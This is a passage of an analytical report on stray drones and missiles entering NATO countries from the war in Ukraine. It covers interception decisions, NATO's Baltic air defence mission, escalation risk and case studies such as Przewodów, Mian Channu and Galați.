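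Officials also have to decide whether to warn the public. On the night of 20 August 2026, Romanian radar detected a group of targets near the Ukrainian border at 02:23, and two Spanish F-18s and a Romanian helicopter took off to monitor them. Residents were sent a phone alert at 03:20, 57 minutes after the detection and one minute before a drone entered Romania 13 km east of Galați, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Press release No. 168* (2026).

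An earlier alert would have given people more time to reach shelter. It would also have woken them for any drone that turned back or hit a port in Ukraine, where most of the drones near that border are heading. On 27 July the Romanian authorities sent an alert at 08:47, six minutes before two F-16s took off. The ministry said that the drone briefly entered Romanian airspace and left for Ukraine, but that the alert stayed in force until 10:09. People may start to ignore such alerts if they come several times a week.

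### Reasons to hold fire

A commander may let a drone fly on even after finding and identifying it. On 13 September 2025, two Romanian F-16s took off at 18:05 during a Russian attack on Ukraine's Danube ports. They found a drone inside Romania at 18:23 and followed it until they lost radar contact about 20 km south-west of Chilia Veche, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Romanian Air Forces Intercept Unmanned Aerial Vehicle in National Airspace*. The ministry said the drone had not flown over populated areas or posed an imminent threat. Ionuț Moșteanu, then defence minister, said the pilots had weighed the risk of collateral damage and decided not to fire.

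The risk to people on the ground is the most common reason governments hesitate to shoot down a drone. A drone hit at an altitude of 1,000 metres while flying at 180 km/h will travel about 700 metres further before it reaches the ground, if we ignore air resistance. Its warhead may then explode. A missile that misses can land much further away. At that speed the drone covers 3 km a minute, so an intercepting pilot has ten minutes to identify it, get permission and fire while it crosses a 30 km stretch of farmland between two towns.

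Near a border, missiles and debris can also land in another country. Mediafax (2026) reported that in February 2026 Ukrainian air defences shot down a drone about 100 metres from Chilia Veche, a Romanian village across a branch of the Danube from Ukraine, and that Romania prepared to search its side for debris. The risk would be more serious at Narva, an Estonian city separated from Russia only by a river, because a NATO missile fired eastwards there could miss and land in a Russian town.

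Another reason is that radar operators may have detected a balloon, a smuggler's drone or a light aircraft with a broken radio rather than a military drone. The Estonian Defence Forces call visual identification vital when engaging targets in peacetime. Pilots need to know that nobody is on board and, if possible, whether the drone carries a warhead, but they don't need to know whose it is.

The last reason not to shoot is cost. A short-range air-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand dollars, while a Gerbera decoy probably costs around ten thousand. But the defender should compare the missile's price with the damage the drone could do, and the damage from a Geran-2 hitting a block of flats would far exceed the price of any missile. Cost matters more when many decoys arrive together, since shooting at all of them could use up missiles the country needs for real attacks.

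Cheaper weapons would help with that. ABC News' *Romania scrambles F-16 jets and downs a suspected Russian drone* (2026) explains that Romania has bought MEROPS, a system that launches drones about a metre long to bring down Shaheds. Latvia also uses interceptor drones. The one it launched on 27 November 2026 returned to its launch site, which a missile can't do. But cheap interceptors still drop debris, and defenders still have to detect the target first.

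### The house at Wyryki

During the Russian drone incursion of 9–10 September 2025, an F-35 fired an AIM-9X Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile, over eastern Poland. The missile hit the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola and its warhead exploded, damaging the house, neighbouring buildings and two cars. Nobody was hurt.

Many people at first assumed that a drone had hit the house. About a week later, the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a longer-range AMRAAM missile from an F-16 had hit it and failed to explode. Prosecutors eventually reached different conclusions about the aircraft, the missile and the warhead. The public did not get a reliable account quickly, even though the weapon belonged to the defending side.

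The District Prosecutor's Office in Lublin closed the case in 2026, according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). Prosecutors found that the pilot had fired on a direct order from the Operational Commander of Poland's armed forces, under procedures meant to protect civilians from approaching drones. Although the act formally met the criteria for endangering several people, they concluded that the commander and pilots had acted within their authority and committed no crime. They called the damage an "unavoidable collateral consequence" of a rapid response.

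That conclusion concerns criminal liability, not whether the shot was worth the risk. An AIM-9X warhead weighs about 9 kg, and military prosecutors found that the great majority of the drones that night carried no explosives, so the missile may have been more dangerous than the drone it missed. The commander could not have known this at the time, and if the drone had been a Geran-2, it would have carried at least five times as much explosive as the missile. Still, the case is a good argument for choosing where to fire, because the same miss over a forest would have damaged only trees.

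### The shootdowns of 2026

NATO first shot down a drone over the Baltic states on 19 May 2026. The drone entered south-eastern Estonia from Russia around noon. Two Romanian F-16s from Šiauliai in Lithuania were already in the air on a training flight. Their pilots identified the drone visually, and one jet destroyed it with a single missile at 12:14. A Latvian control centre directed the operation. Estonian defence minister Hanno Pevkur explained in LRT's *NATO fighter jet stationed in Lithuania shoots down drone in Estonia* (2026) that the three Baltic states share airspace surveillance. Estonia's Internal Security Service opened a criminal investigation into an attack on air traffic safety.

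Jets happened to be in the air already, and would have needed several more minutes if they had been on the ground. Daylight also made the drone easier to identify.

On 8 June a French Rafale shot down a drone near Berzgale in Latvia, about 30 km from the Russian border, or ten minutes' flight for a propeller-driven drone. Latvia's defence minister, Raivis Melnis, said NATO command took the final decision (Sytas and Laizans, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*, 2026). The authorities had warned people in eastern Latvia to stay indoors, and nobody was hurt. Soldiers searched rural areas for debris that afternoon. NATO jets shot down another drone over Latvia on 14 August, and the alliance opened an investigation (CNA, *NATO jets shoot down drone in Latvian airspace*, 2026).

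Romania followed its first shootdown with two more in two days. On 25 July an F-16 shot down a drone over unpopulated land near the Ukrainian border, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Second Drone Shot Down by a Romanian Air Force F-16*. On 26 July radar detected a target south-east of Sulina at 09:29 and F-16s took off three minutes later, the ministry said. One shot the drone down over Romanian territorial waters at 10:13. Firing is much easier over the sea, provided no ships are below. On 16 August a Spanish F-18 shot down a Geran-2 that had crossed Moldova and entered Romania north of Galați, according to Romania Insider's *Romania shoots down fourth Russian drone on national territory* (2026).

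| Date | Place | Aircraft | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | Wyryki-Wola, Poland | F-35 | missile hit a house | hromadske |
| 19 May 2026 | Estonia | Romanian F-16 | shot down | Estonian Defence Forces |
| 8 June 2026 | Berzgale, Latvia | French Rafale | shot down | Sytas and Laizans |
| 24 July 2026 | Padina, Romania | Romanian F-16 | shot down 83 minutes after detection | thepublic.info |
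| 25 July 2026 | Romania, near Ukraine | Romanian F-16 | shot down | Romanian Ministry of National Defence |
| 26 July 2026 | Romanian waters off the Danube delta | Romanian F-16 | shot down 44 minutes after detection | ABC News |
| 14 August 2026 | Latvia | NATO jets | shot down | CNA |
| 16 August 2026 | Romania, north of Galați | Spanish F-18 | shot down | Romania Insider |

An Italian jet shot down another drone over Lithuania on 15 September. These shootdowns make interception look more reliable than it is, because they leave out the drones that nobody fired at. By 26 July, Romania had counted 18 Russian drones entering its airspace that year and had shot down three.

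### Two failed attempts over Lithuania

On the night of 10–11 November 2026, Lithuania watched three drones over Belarus turn towards Latvia without entering Lithuania. At about 1:20 a.m. it detected a fourth. That drone entered Lithuania near Druskininkai in the south, crossed briefly into Poland, then flew north past Marijampolė, Kaunas and Panevėžys and left for Latvia, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026).

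Rear Admiral Giedrius Premeneckas, chief of the Lithuanian armed forces' defence staff, described the interception in BNS's *Kariuomenė* (2026). Pilots identified the drone visually around Kaunas, Lithuania's second-largest city, but could not fire because falling debris might have caused damage there. Conditions then worsened, and the jets needed several passes before they could shoot. Both attempts to destroy the drone failed. One missile missed and self-destructed, and its remains fell in the Biržai district in the north.

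Premeneckas declined to list the reasons for the failure. A small piston engine gives off far less heat than a jet engine, which makes it a harder target for a heat-seeking missile, and cloud can hide that heat. But the public account doesn't show which missile the jets fired or whether either factor mattered.

At 3:55 a.m. the police activated an emergency plan and sent anti-terrorist officers, forensic experts and soldiers to the village of Eiminiškės, where the missile had come down (Daily Baltic's *Missile fired at drone falls in Biržai district* (2026)). They had no drone to examine. Premeneckas thought Russian electronic warfare might have diverted the drone from that night's Ukrainian attack, but said he had no confirmed information about whose it was. Shooting it down would probably have given Lithuania the evidence to identify it.

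Balloons added to the confusion. Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (2026) reported dozens of suspected sightings. Landing restrictions affected three flights and about 470 passengers.

### From air policing to air defence

NATO jets have patrolled the Baltic states' airspace since the three countries joined in 2004. Their original mission was air policing, which mostly means identifying and escorting aircraft that break the rules. At their July 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO leaders agreed to turn it into an air defence mission. The change took effect on 1 August, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission* and the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Pevkur at meeting with Portuguese Defence Minister Melo* (2026). Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) reports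 that Lithuania's defence ministry has also confirmed that NATO reclassified the fighters in August.

NATO's new Baltic air defence mission can use the alliance's whole integrated air and missile defence system, which links jets with ground-based missiles, sensors and command centres. European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) says the mission also gives allied forces wider authority to destroy threatening objects. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* says authority to fire now belongs to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who delegates it to the pilot through an air operations centre in Uedem, Germany. Pevkur said that once the crew has identified a threat and ruled out collateral damage, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button".

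Countries can still place caveats on how their own jets are used, so a French pilot and an Italian pilot flying the same mission may have different rules. A state could, for example, forbid its crews from firing near the Russian border.

Großwald calls this the only capability from the summit that NATO could deliver instantly, because nobody has to build or ship anything, and says it removes minutes of consultation. That probably overstates the change, because faster permission helps only when the pilot is waiting for permission. NATO command had already made the decision to fire over Latvia on 8 June, almost two months before the new mission began. Romania and Spain were still flying air policing missions when they shot down drones in July and August. In November the new authority was in place over Lithuania, but the drone escaped, first because it was over a city and then because the shots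 failed.

The name has also been slow to change. In December, the German government's information site still called the mission air policing in *German armed forces take over NATO air policing in the Baltic states* (2026).

National law had begun to change earlier. Romania passed a law in 2025 that lets its forces destroy intruding drones in peacetime, but its defence council approved the detailed rules only in late September, after the F-16 pilots had held fire. Lithuania's parliament voted that month to let the army shoot down any drone that violates its airspace. The previous rules had required more evidence of a threat, which a pilot can rarely get by looking at a drone.

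### Shelter orders and a fallen government

Political pressure on these decisions grew quickly in May 2026. Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned on 10 May after a drone exploded at the Rēzekne oil depot. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa resigned on 14 May after Sprūds's party, the Progressives, withdrew its support.

The drones triggered the collapse of Latvia's coalition government, though a stronger government might have lost only a minister. The coalition's parties had split in 2025 over whether Latvia should leave the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, and an election was due in October 2026.

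On 20 May Lithuania told people in Vilnius to take shelter because of a suspected drone. Reuters reported that the airport closed, trains stopped, schools and kindergartens took children to shelters, and members of parliament sheltered underground. Nobody had confirmed the drone's origin. The order is easy to defend, since an armed drone over a capital could kill many people, but it also showed that a suspected drone can disrupt a city without exploding.

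These events gave ministers a strong reason to be seen to act. A minister had just lost his job over a drone that got through when Latvia's next prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, publicly praised the "swift decision-making" behind the shootdown of 8 June. Polish prosecutors, by contrast, would clear the people responsible for a missile that hit a house. If other governments follow the same pattern, officials will risk more by holding fire than by firing. That might save lives when a drone is armed, but it could also encourage riskier shots at decoys.

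### Making crossings less dangerous

Ukraine could reduce crossings by moving its routes further from NATO borders. President Gitanas Nausėda of Lithuania warned Kyiv that its drones must avoid Lithuanian airspace, according to Via Baltica (2026), and Pevkur asked for routes as far from NATO territory as possible. Ukraine's foreign ministry says it already chooses paths that minimise the threat to its allies. Outsiders can't check this because Ukraine keeps its routes secret, for good military reasons. It could make a more useful promise without revealing them, such as keeping its drones a minimum distance from the border. Baltic radars could check this for the part of the route they can see.

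On 3 June, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine was preparing teams to help Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania counter drones (Marica, 2026, *Ukraine to send counter-drone experts to Romania and Baltic states, Zelensky says*). Ukrainian crews have far more practice than any NATO air force at finding and shooting down Geran and Gerbera drones. But some of their methods will transfer badly, because a country at peace may not accept the falling debris that Ukraine tolerates while under attack every night.

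Shared sensor data has already proved useful. Forces from four countries worked together on the Estonian shootdown, and on 10–11 November Lithuania, Poland and Latvia each had part of the same drone's track. Sharing helps most with low-flying drones, because one country's radar may detect a drone while the horizon still blocks its neighbour's. If Latvia detects a drone 60 km before it reaches Estonia, Estonian officials gain 20 minutes if they receive the track at once, but might gain only ten if somebody has to phone.

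Ukraine could report when and where it lost contact with a drone, which no radar in the Baltic states can detect. It did report a lost drone during the attack of 18 October 2026, when one crashed in Lithuania. An automatic message would let neighbours send up jets earlier, but a leak would reveal to Russia where its jamming works.

The same data would help a joint investigation afterwards. Estonia has already done part of this by consulting Ukrainian experts about the Auvere drone. An investigation that included Russia would be much more informative, but neither side would have much reason to trust the other's records.

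Belarus has sometimes warned its neighbours. It said it had exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania during the September 2025 incursion. On the evening of 10 November 2026 it told Lithuania's defence minister that drones might be approaching, according to Vesti (2026), a Russian state outlet citing the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT. Drones did approach that night. A warning sent when a drone is still 50 km from the border gives about 17 minutes' notice, more than many radars can provide for a low-flying target.

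The record is mixed, however. The Belarusian military also warned Latvia and Lithuania of a drone on 20 May, the day of the Vilnius shelter order, but Via Baltica reports that nobody detected it. It isn't clear whether the warning prompted the shelter order. The drone may have turned back or crashed in Belarus, or the warning may have been wrong. Belarus is also Russia's ally and could in principle use false warnings to empty a capital's streets. Lithuania can reduce that risk by searching the sky and readying jets when it receives a warning, but sounding sirens only when its own sensors detect something.

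### The 1989 agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union once had formal rules for forces that entered the other side's territory unintentionally or because of force majeure. They set these rules in the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which they signed in Moscow in June 1989 and which took effect in January 1990. The agreement also covered dangerous uses of lasers, disruption in jointly agreed areas of special caution, and harmful interference with command and control networks.

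The agreement required commanders to contact each other on agreed radio frequencies, using set phrases and signals, and to resolve the incident without threatening or using force. This let both sides treat a crossing as an accident while they found out what had happened. A joint military commission reviewed how the rules worked.

Interception procedures work better with a lost pilot, who can answer the radio, follow another aircraft and land. A one-way attack drone can do none of these, so the state that launched it would have to contact the government whose airspace it entered. That state may not know that its drone has strayed, and calling would mean admitting that the drone was its own. Ukraine can admit this fairly easily to friendly governments, but Russia would be giving up the deniability it has used after most crossings.

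The rule on interference might be just as relevant today, since jamming and spoofing send many of the drones astray. But the agreement was between Washington and Moscow, so even if both still honoured it, it would not cover a Russian drone over Romania or a Ukrainian one over Estonia.

The closest equivalent with wider membership is the Vienna Document, a set of military confidence-building rules that the countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe last updated in 2011. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and NATO's European members all adopted it. Under it, states should quickly report hazardous military incidents through named contact points so that others don't misread them. Russia stopped supplying its yearly military data under the document in 2023, and there is no public sign that any state uses the incident procedure for stray drones.

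American and Russian commanders also opened a phone line in March 2022 to avoid clashes around Ukraine, and had reportedly used it only once by that November. They could use it to send an urgent message about a drone, but Latvia or Romania would have to go through Washington. That may take too long, because a Geran-2 crosses 30 km of Latvia in ten minutes.

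## Can a stray drone start a wider war?

No stray drone has yet led to fighting between Russia and a NATO country. One drone does too little damage to force anybody into a war, so a wider war would require further decisions by governments. The risk depends mostly on how ministers and commanders interpret the crossing and how they feel they must respond.

A conflict escalates when it becomes more intense or spreads to new places. Since the 1960s, strategists have compared escalation to climbing a ladder, on which an air strike is a higher rung than a diplomatic protest. In deliberate escalation, a government escalates because it expects to gain something. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts on purpose, but its rival sees the act as more hostile than the government intended. Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody ordered, such as a lost drone hitting a house. The Lithuanian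 analyst Linas Kojala warned Reuters in May 2026 of "a risk of an unintended escalation", by which he could have meant either inadvertent or accidental escalation.

### How the chain could run

A government might misread a crossing. Suppose Russia sends twenty unarmed decoys into Poland to test Polish radars. Poland takes them for the start of an attack and moves troops and missile batteries towards Belarus. Russian commanders see the movement, fear a NATO strike and put their own forces on alert, which seems to confirm what Poland feared. This would be inadvertent escalation, because both sides acted deliberately but neither wanted a war.

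Deaths could also force a response. Ministers can wait for investigators if a Geran-2 destroys an empty warehouse, but if it hits a full hospital, they will face demands for action that day, long before anyone knows why the drone was there. The escalation would then start by accident, although every later step would be deliberate.

An interception could hit the wrong target. If a NATO missile missed a drone near Narva and killed Russians, Moscow would have to decide whether NATO had fired at Russia. A pilot might also mistake a light aircraft for a drone at night.

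The most dangerous response would be an air strike on the launch site. It would kill Russian soldiers on Russian soil, and Russia might reply by bombing the base the jets came from, even if the government that ordered the strike saw it as limited and fair because it destroyed only the launchers that had sent the drone. This escalation would be deliberate at first but could then go much further than either side had planned. Russia has also warned that it would fire back if Ukraine launched drones from the Baltic states, so a false belief in Moscow that this had happened could cause the same escalation.

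Such an exchange lasts longer the more often each side retaliates. Suppose each side retaliates with probability *q* when it is hit and otherwise lets the matter drop. One accident then leads on average to *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + …, or *q*/(1 − *q*), retaliatory strikes. If *q* is 0.5, that's one strike, but if *q* is 0.9, it's nine. When accidents are common, a government that sometimes chooses not to retaliate can therefore avoid a lot of fighting, though a hostile neighbour may take advantage of its restraint.

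### Does it help that nobody is on board?

In October 2015, Türkiye shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Türkiye shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) argues that Russia responded differently because the jet had a crew. A government that has lost only a machine feels less anger and sees less need to destroy whatever shot it down. The government can also keep quiet about the loss more easily, because there is no dead or captured pilot.

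The two incidents differed in other ways, so they can't prove the argument. But the jet case is reassuring in itself, because Russia did not attack the NATO member's territory even after that member shot down a crewed Russian warplane.

Lin-Greenberg tested the idea with wargames. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, which acted as American military planners. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had been killed. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

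| Response | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to the wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

Of the seven teams, the three that chose strikes were the three assigned the crewed-aircraft scenario. If those teams would have chosen strikes whatever the type of aircraft, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would give that scenario to exactly those three. The result is notable for such a small experiment, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

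The players' discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But the drone teams still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one team planned to escort later drones with fighters and threatened to use force next time. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a stronger response.

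He then gave a similar scenario to 158 American military officers in a survey. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with cases in which a pilot had survived, so a pilot's death alone doesn't explain the difference.

These results come from American military personnel, and elected politicians in Warsaw or Moscow may think differently. Nobody played the opposing country, Katunia, so the games show how a country might first respond but not whether its opponent would retaliate.

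The opposite argument is that drones encourage risk-taking because losing one matters less than losing a crewed aircraft. A government may send a drone where it would never send a pilot, and its rival may shoot more readily because it expects no retaliation. Lin-Greenberg found some support for the second point in another wargame. According to Space Daily, he argues in his book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that states can clash at a level that wasn't available before.

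Both arguments can be right, because one is about how often incidents happen and the other is about how dangerous each one is. If drones make incidents ten times as common but each is a fifth as likely to escalate, the total risk doubles.

### A lost drone is not a damaged home

Lin-Greenberg ran experiments on how a country reacts when it loses a drone. Russia is in this position when a Romanian F-16 destroys a Geran over Romania, and the results suggest that it is unlikely to retaliate. There is no public sign that Russia responded with force to any of the 2026 shootdowns.

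Romania's position is very different when a Geran hits a block of flats, because the drone endangers people on the ground even though it carries no crew. If four residents died, the case would look more like the lost MC-12 than the lost Predator, except that the dead would be civilians at home. The lack of a pilot could even make things worse, because there would be no survivor from the aircraft to say that it was a mistake.

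Research on other weapons also suggests that deaths strongly affect public support for retaliation. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks to 2,028 people in several countries. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger was the main link between seeing the attack and wanting to retaliate. However, terrorists attack on purpose, so the experiment can't show how much a believable claim of accident would reduce that anger.

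Such a claim may help less than expected. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care. Of those who heard this version, 82 per cent said he had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those told instead that the programme would help the environment, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally.

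A Russian crew that jams drones near a port without caring where they land is in much the same position as the chairman in Knobe's experiment. People in Latvia might call the result deliberate even if they believed Russia's claim that it was protecting the port. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that saying "we didn't mean it" would calm people, but it doesn't show how often that would fail, because participants were judging a businessman in a story rather than choosing a military response.

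Work from 2025 and 2026 on incursions into NATO countries is largely policy and legal analysis. Real cases give better evidence of how governments behave under pressure. Three are especially useful because a missile or drone landed in a country its crew apparently hadn't aimed at.

### Przewodów, November 2022

At about 3:40 p.m. on 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an explosion killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów, about 6 km from the border. That evening American media quoted an intelligence official who said Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Charter97 (2022), a Belarusian news site, relayed a Polish journalist's report that an expert thought the wreckage resembled a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile.

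Poland's foreign ministry said a Russian-produced rocket had caused the blast (Ojewska, 2022, Bloomberg). This wording pointed to Russia but did not establish who had fired the rocket, because Ukraine also uses Soviet-era air-defence missiles. Some people were already calling for NATO to invoke Article 4 or Article 5, according to the news aggregator Improve the News.

The most senior leaders were more careful. President Andrzej Duda said Poland had no conclusive evidence of who had fired the missile. The G7 leaders, who were in Indonesia for a G20 summit, held an emergency meeting. President Joe Biden said after the meeting, about eleven hours after the explosion, that the missile's trajectory made it unlikely that it had come from Russia. By early afternoon on 16 November, Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had both said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile.

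Poland raised the readiness of some military units and considered requesting Article 4 consultations, but dropped the idea. Later that month Duda said investigators had established that the missile was Ukrainian, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian air defense missile fell in Poland but Russia is to blame* (2022).

Biden could speak so early because the allies had good tracking data, reportedly including a track from a NATO aircraft. A drone flying at 50 metres might leave no such track, and leaders would then have to stay patient for much longer. The allies could also express anger at Russia without treating it as the attacker. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) called the deaths a direct result of Russia's invasion and its decision to bombard infrastructure across Ukraine, whoever had fired the missile.

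### An Indian missile in Pakistan, March 2022

At 6:43 p.m. on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air defences detected a fast object over India. It turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. It damaged property but hurt nobody, and Pakistan said it was unarmed.

Pakistan's military spokesman publicly described the flight the next evening and demanded an explanation. On 11 March, India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused a missile to be fired accidentally. It called the incident "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry. Pakistan criticised India for taking two days to admit it and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not accept. In August, India dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

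Pakistan may have come close to firing back. Bloomberg reported a week after the incident, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile but held off because a first assessment suggested something was wrong. If so, a quick and correct guess by Pakistan prevented a strike between two nuclear-armed states. India gave Pakistan little help, since it reportedly didn't use the military hotline.

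That guess was easier to make because firing a single missile, with no warhead and no apparent target, on a quiet evening would be an unlikely way to start a war. The same malfunction would have looked like another attack in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other for four days.

### Galați, May 2026

Two Romanian F-16s took off at 1:19 a.m. on 29 May 2026, during a Russian attack near the Danube. Their pilots had permission to fire, but at about 2 a.m. a Geran-2 drone hit the roof of a ten-storey block of flats in Galați. According to Marica's *Ukraine war*, investigators found that its entire explosive charge had gone off. The explosion started a fire in a tenth-floor flat, and about 70 residents had to leave. Local media identified the two people injured as a woman and a 14-year-old boy, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian drone hits apartment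 building in Romania, injuring two* (2026).

Romania had radar data and wreckage, so it named the drone's type and origin the same day. NPR's *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2* quotes President Nicușor Dan as saying there was "no ambiguity about the author" and promising "proportional measures". The main caution came from General Gheorghe Maxim, who said on behalf of the armed forces that the strike "is not an attack from Russia against Romania". The two statements are compatible because Dan was talking about responsibility and Maxim about intent, and together they let Romania condemn Russia without having to fight it.

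Russia's foreign ministry called the reports unsubstantiated, and later that day President Vladimir Putin suggested that the drone might be Ukrainian (Ford, Majumdar and Hubenko, *Romania*, 2026).

Romania summoned the Russian ambassador and convened its national defence council, according to Daily Sabah's *Russian drone strikes Romanian building, sparks NATO, EU outrage* (2026). It also closed Russia's consulate general in Constanța and expelled the consul general. Moscow promised a reply the same day, according to Realitatea.NET's *Kremlinul amenință cu represalii, prin vocea Mariei Zaharova* (2026). Almost four weeks later, it closed Romania's consulate in St Petersburg and expelled the consul there, according to Europa Liberă Moldova's *Rusia închide consulatul României la St. Petersburg*. The exchange over consulates seems to have ended there.

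Romania's allies offered support and equipment. France and Austria summoned their Russian ambassadors, and the European Commission said it was already drafting another set of sanctions. NATO allies spoke informally on the day of the incident but held no formal meeting. By early June, several allies were preparing to strengthen air defences on NATO's eastern flank, Foreign Minister Oana Țoiu said in remarks reported by European Pravda. On 10 June, NATO ambassadors met for almost two hours at Romania's request, and Bucharest asked for more radars and drone interceptors (European Pravda). Eight weeks after Galați, Romanian pilots shot down their first drone over the country, which escalated the response but kept it within Romania's own airspace.

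Luck also helped, as a full Geran-2 charge exploded on an occupied building at night and caused only minor injuries. In *Mărturia femeii rănite de drona care a explodat* (Ciobanu, 2026), the woman who lived in the burning flat recalls shouting for her child while the hall was on fire. If the drone had hit a few metres lower, Dan might have had to choose "proportional measures" in response to a dozen deaths.

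Governments showed restraint in all three cases, but none combined the most dangerous conditions. At Przewodów, the country responsible turned out to be friendly. India admitted its mistake within two days, and Romania's military didn't believe that Russia had aimed at Galați. Restraint would be harder if a hostile state's drone killed many people, the state denied everything, and there was some evidence that the crew had intended the strike.

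### Poland's missiles in 2026

Poland has since come closer to that test, although with a cruise missile rather than a drone. On 30 July 2026, a heavily armed Russian Kh-101 exploded in a field near Tarnawa-Kolonia, roughly 100 km from the Ukrainian border, and left a 10-metre crater. Prime Minister Donald Tusk visited the site and said there was "no reason to think the target was Poland", according to the Jerusalem Post. But his deputy defence minister, Cezary Tomczyk, called it "an alliance test" in the Kyiv Independent's *Poland confirms Russian Kh-101 missile fell in Lublin region*.

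Tusk's view of Russia's plans had hardened by September. He told parliament that Polish intelligence had found Russian plans to fire drones and missiles at countries supporting Ukraine and present the strikes as accidents, according to YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026). He said Russia would aim to paralyse NATO or show that Article 5 existed only in theory.

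On 20 November more Russian missiles came down in south-eastern Poland, again without hurting anyone. Officials first reported two missiles and a drone, but prosecutors later identified all three objects as Kh-101s (Semblen's *Three Russian missiles hit Poland; no-fly zone planned*). This time Tusk called it "an intentional provocation". He pointed to an exercise at Nowa Dęba, about 75 km from one of the craters, where 2,800 allied troops were practising for a possible mission in Ukraine after a ceasefire.

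The number of missiles is better evidence for Tusk's view than the timing. The exercise had already lasted 11 days, and Russia bombards Ukraine so often that a large attack was likely during it. Three missiles going astray in one night is harder to explain as separate faults, and a Kh-101 can check its position against the terrain, so it depends less on satellites. But all three may have shared a programming error or a badly planned route. President Donald Trump had told Fox News the day before that Putin had landed "a couple of little missiles, by mistake" in Poland.

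The warning in September probably made Tusk more suspicious of the November missiles. His suspicion is reasonable if the intelligence was good. But Polish leaders now expect Russia to describe attacks as accidents, so a real accident in December 2026 would be received worse than the same accident in July.

Even so, nobody fired back. NATO called the landings a "grave violation", according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026), and Poland began preparing a no-fly zone along its eastern border. On 1 December, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said members still had no consensus on shooting down Russian drones and missiles over Ukraine. Many members fear that doing so would draw the alliance into the war, according to 4Nieuws' *NAVO haalt drones boven Oekraïne niet neer* (2026).

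NATO has looked for ways to penalize Russia without firing at Russians. In September, its leaders pledged to increase support for Kyiv in response to strikes close to alliance territory, according to the Associated Press' *NATO jets shoot down a drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026). After a drone attack on Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany, which governments treated as an attack rather than a stray drone, EU foreign ministers and NATO discussed sanctions and other responses to Russia (airliners.de's *EU-Außenminister und NATO beraten nach Drohnen-Anschlag über Reaktion auf Russland*). These reactions suggest that allied governments would use force only after something much worse than a damaged building.

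### What a calm record can prove

Moldova and Romania alone have officially counted more than 150 incidents. None led to a military exchange with Russia, but that doesn't mean the next one won't.

If there have been exactly 150 incidents, each independent and with the same chance *p* of starting a wider war, the chance that none would do so is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. This is below 5 per cent when *p* is above about 2 per cent, so 2 per cent is the 95% upper bound on the risk per incident. But at that risk, the chance of at least one escalation in the next 100 incidents would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. Moldova would record 100 incidents in five months at November's rate.

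We would also expect a calm record if the true risk were 1 in 10,000 per incident, and the chance of an escalation in the next 100 incidents would then be only 1 per cent. The record fits both that figure and 87 per cent, so it doesn't show that war is 87 per cent likely. It rules out a very high risk per incident, but we can't use it to distinguish a fairly high risk from a low one.

The incidents are probably not independent, because they come in groups. Many drones entered Poland on one night in September 2025, and the government had to decide how to respond to that night as a whole. If the 150 incidents involved only 30 separate decisions, the upper bound would rise from 2 to 9.5 per cent per decision. Earlier incidents also affect how countries respond to later ones. Officials who have calmly handled ten strays have a routine for the next, but voters may lose patience after repeated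 nights in shelters.

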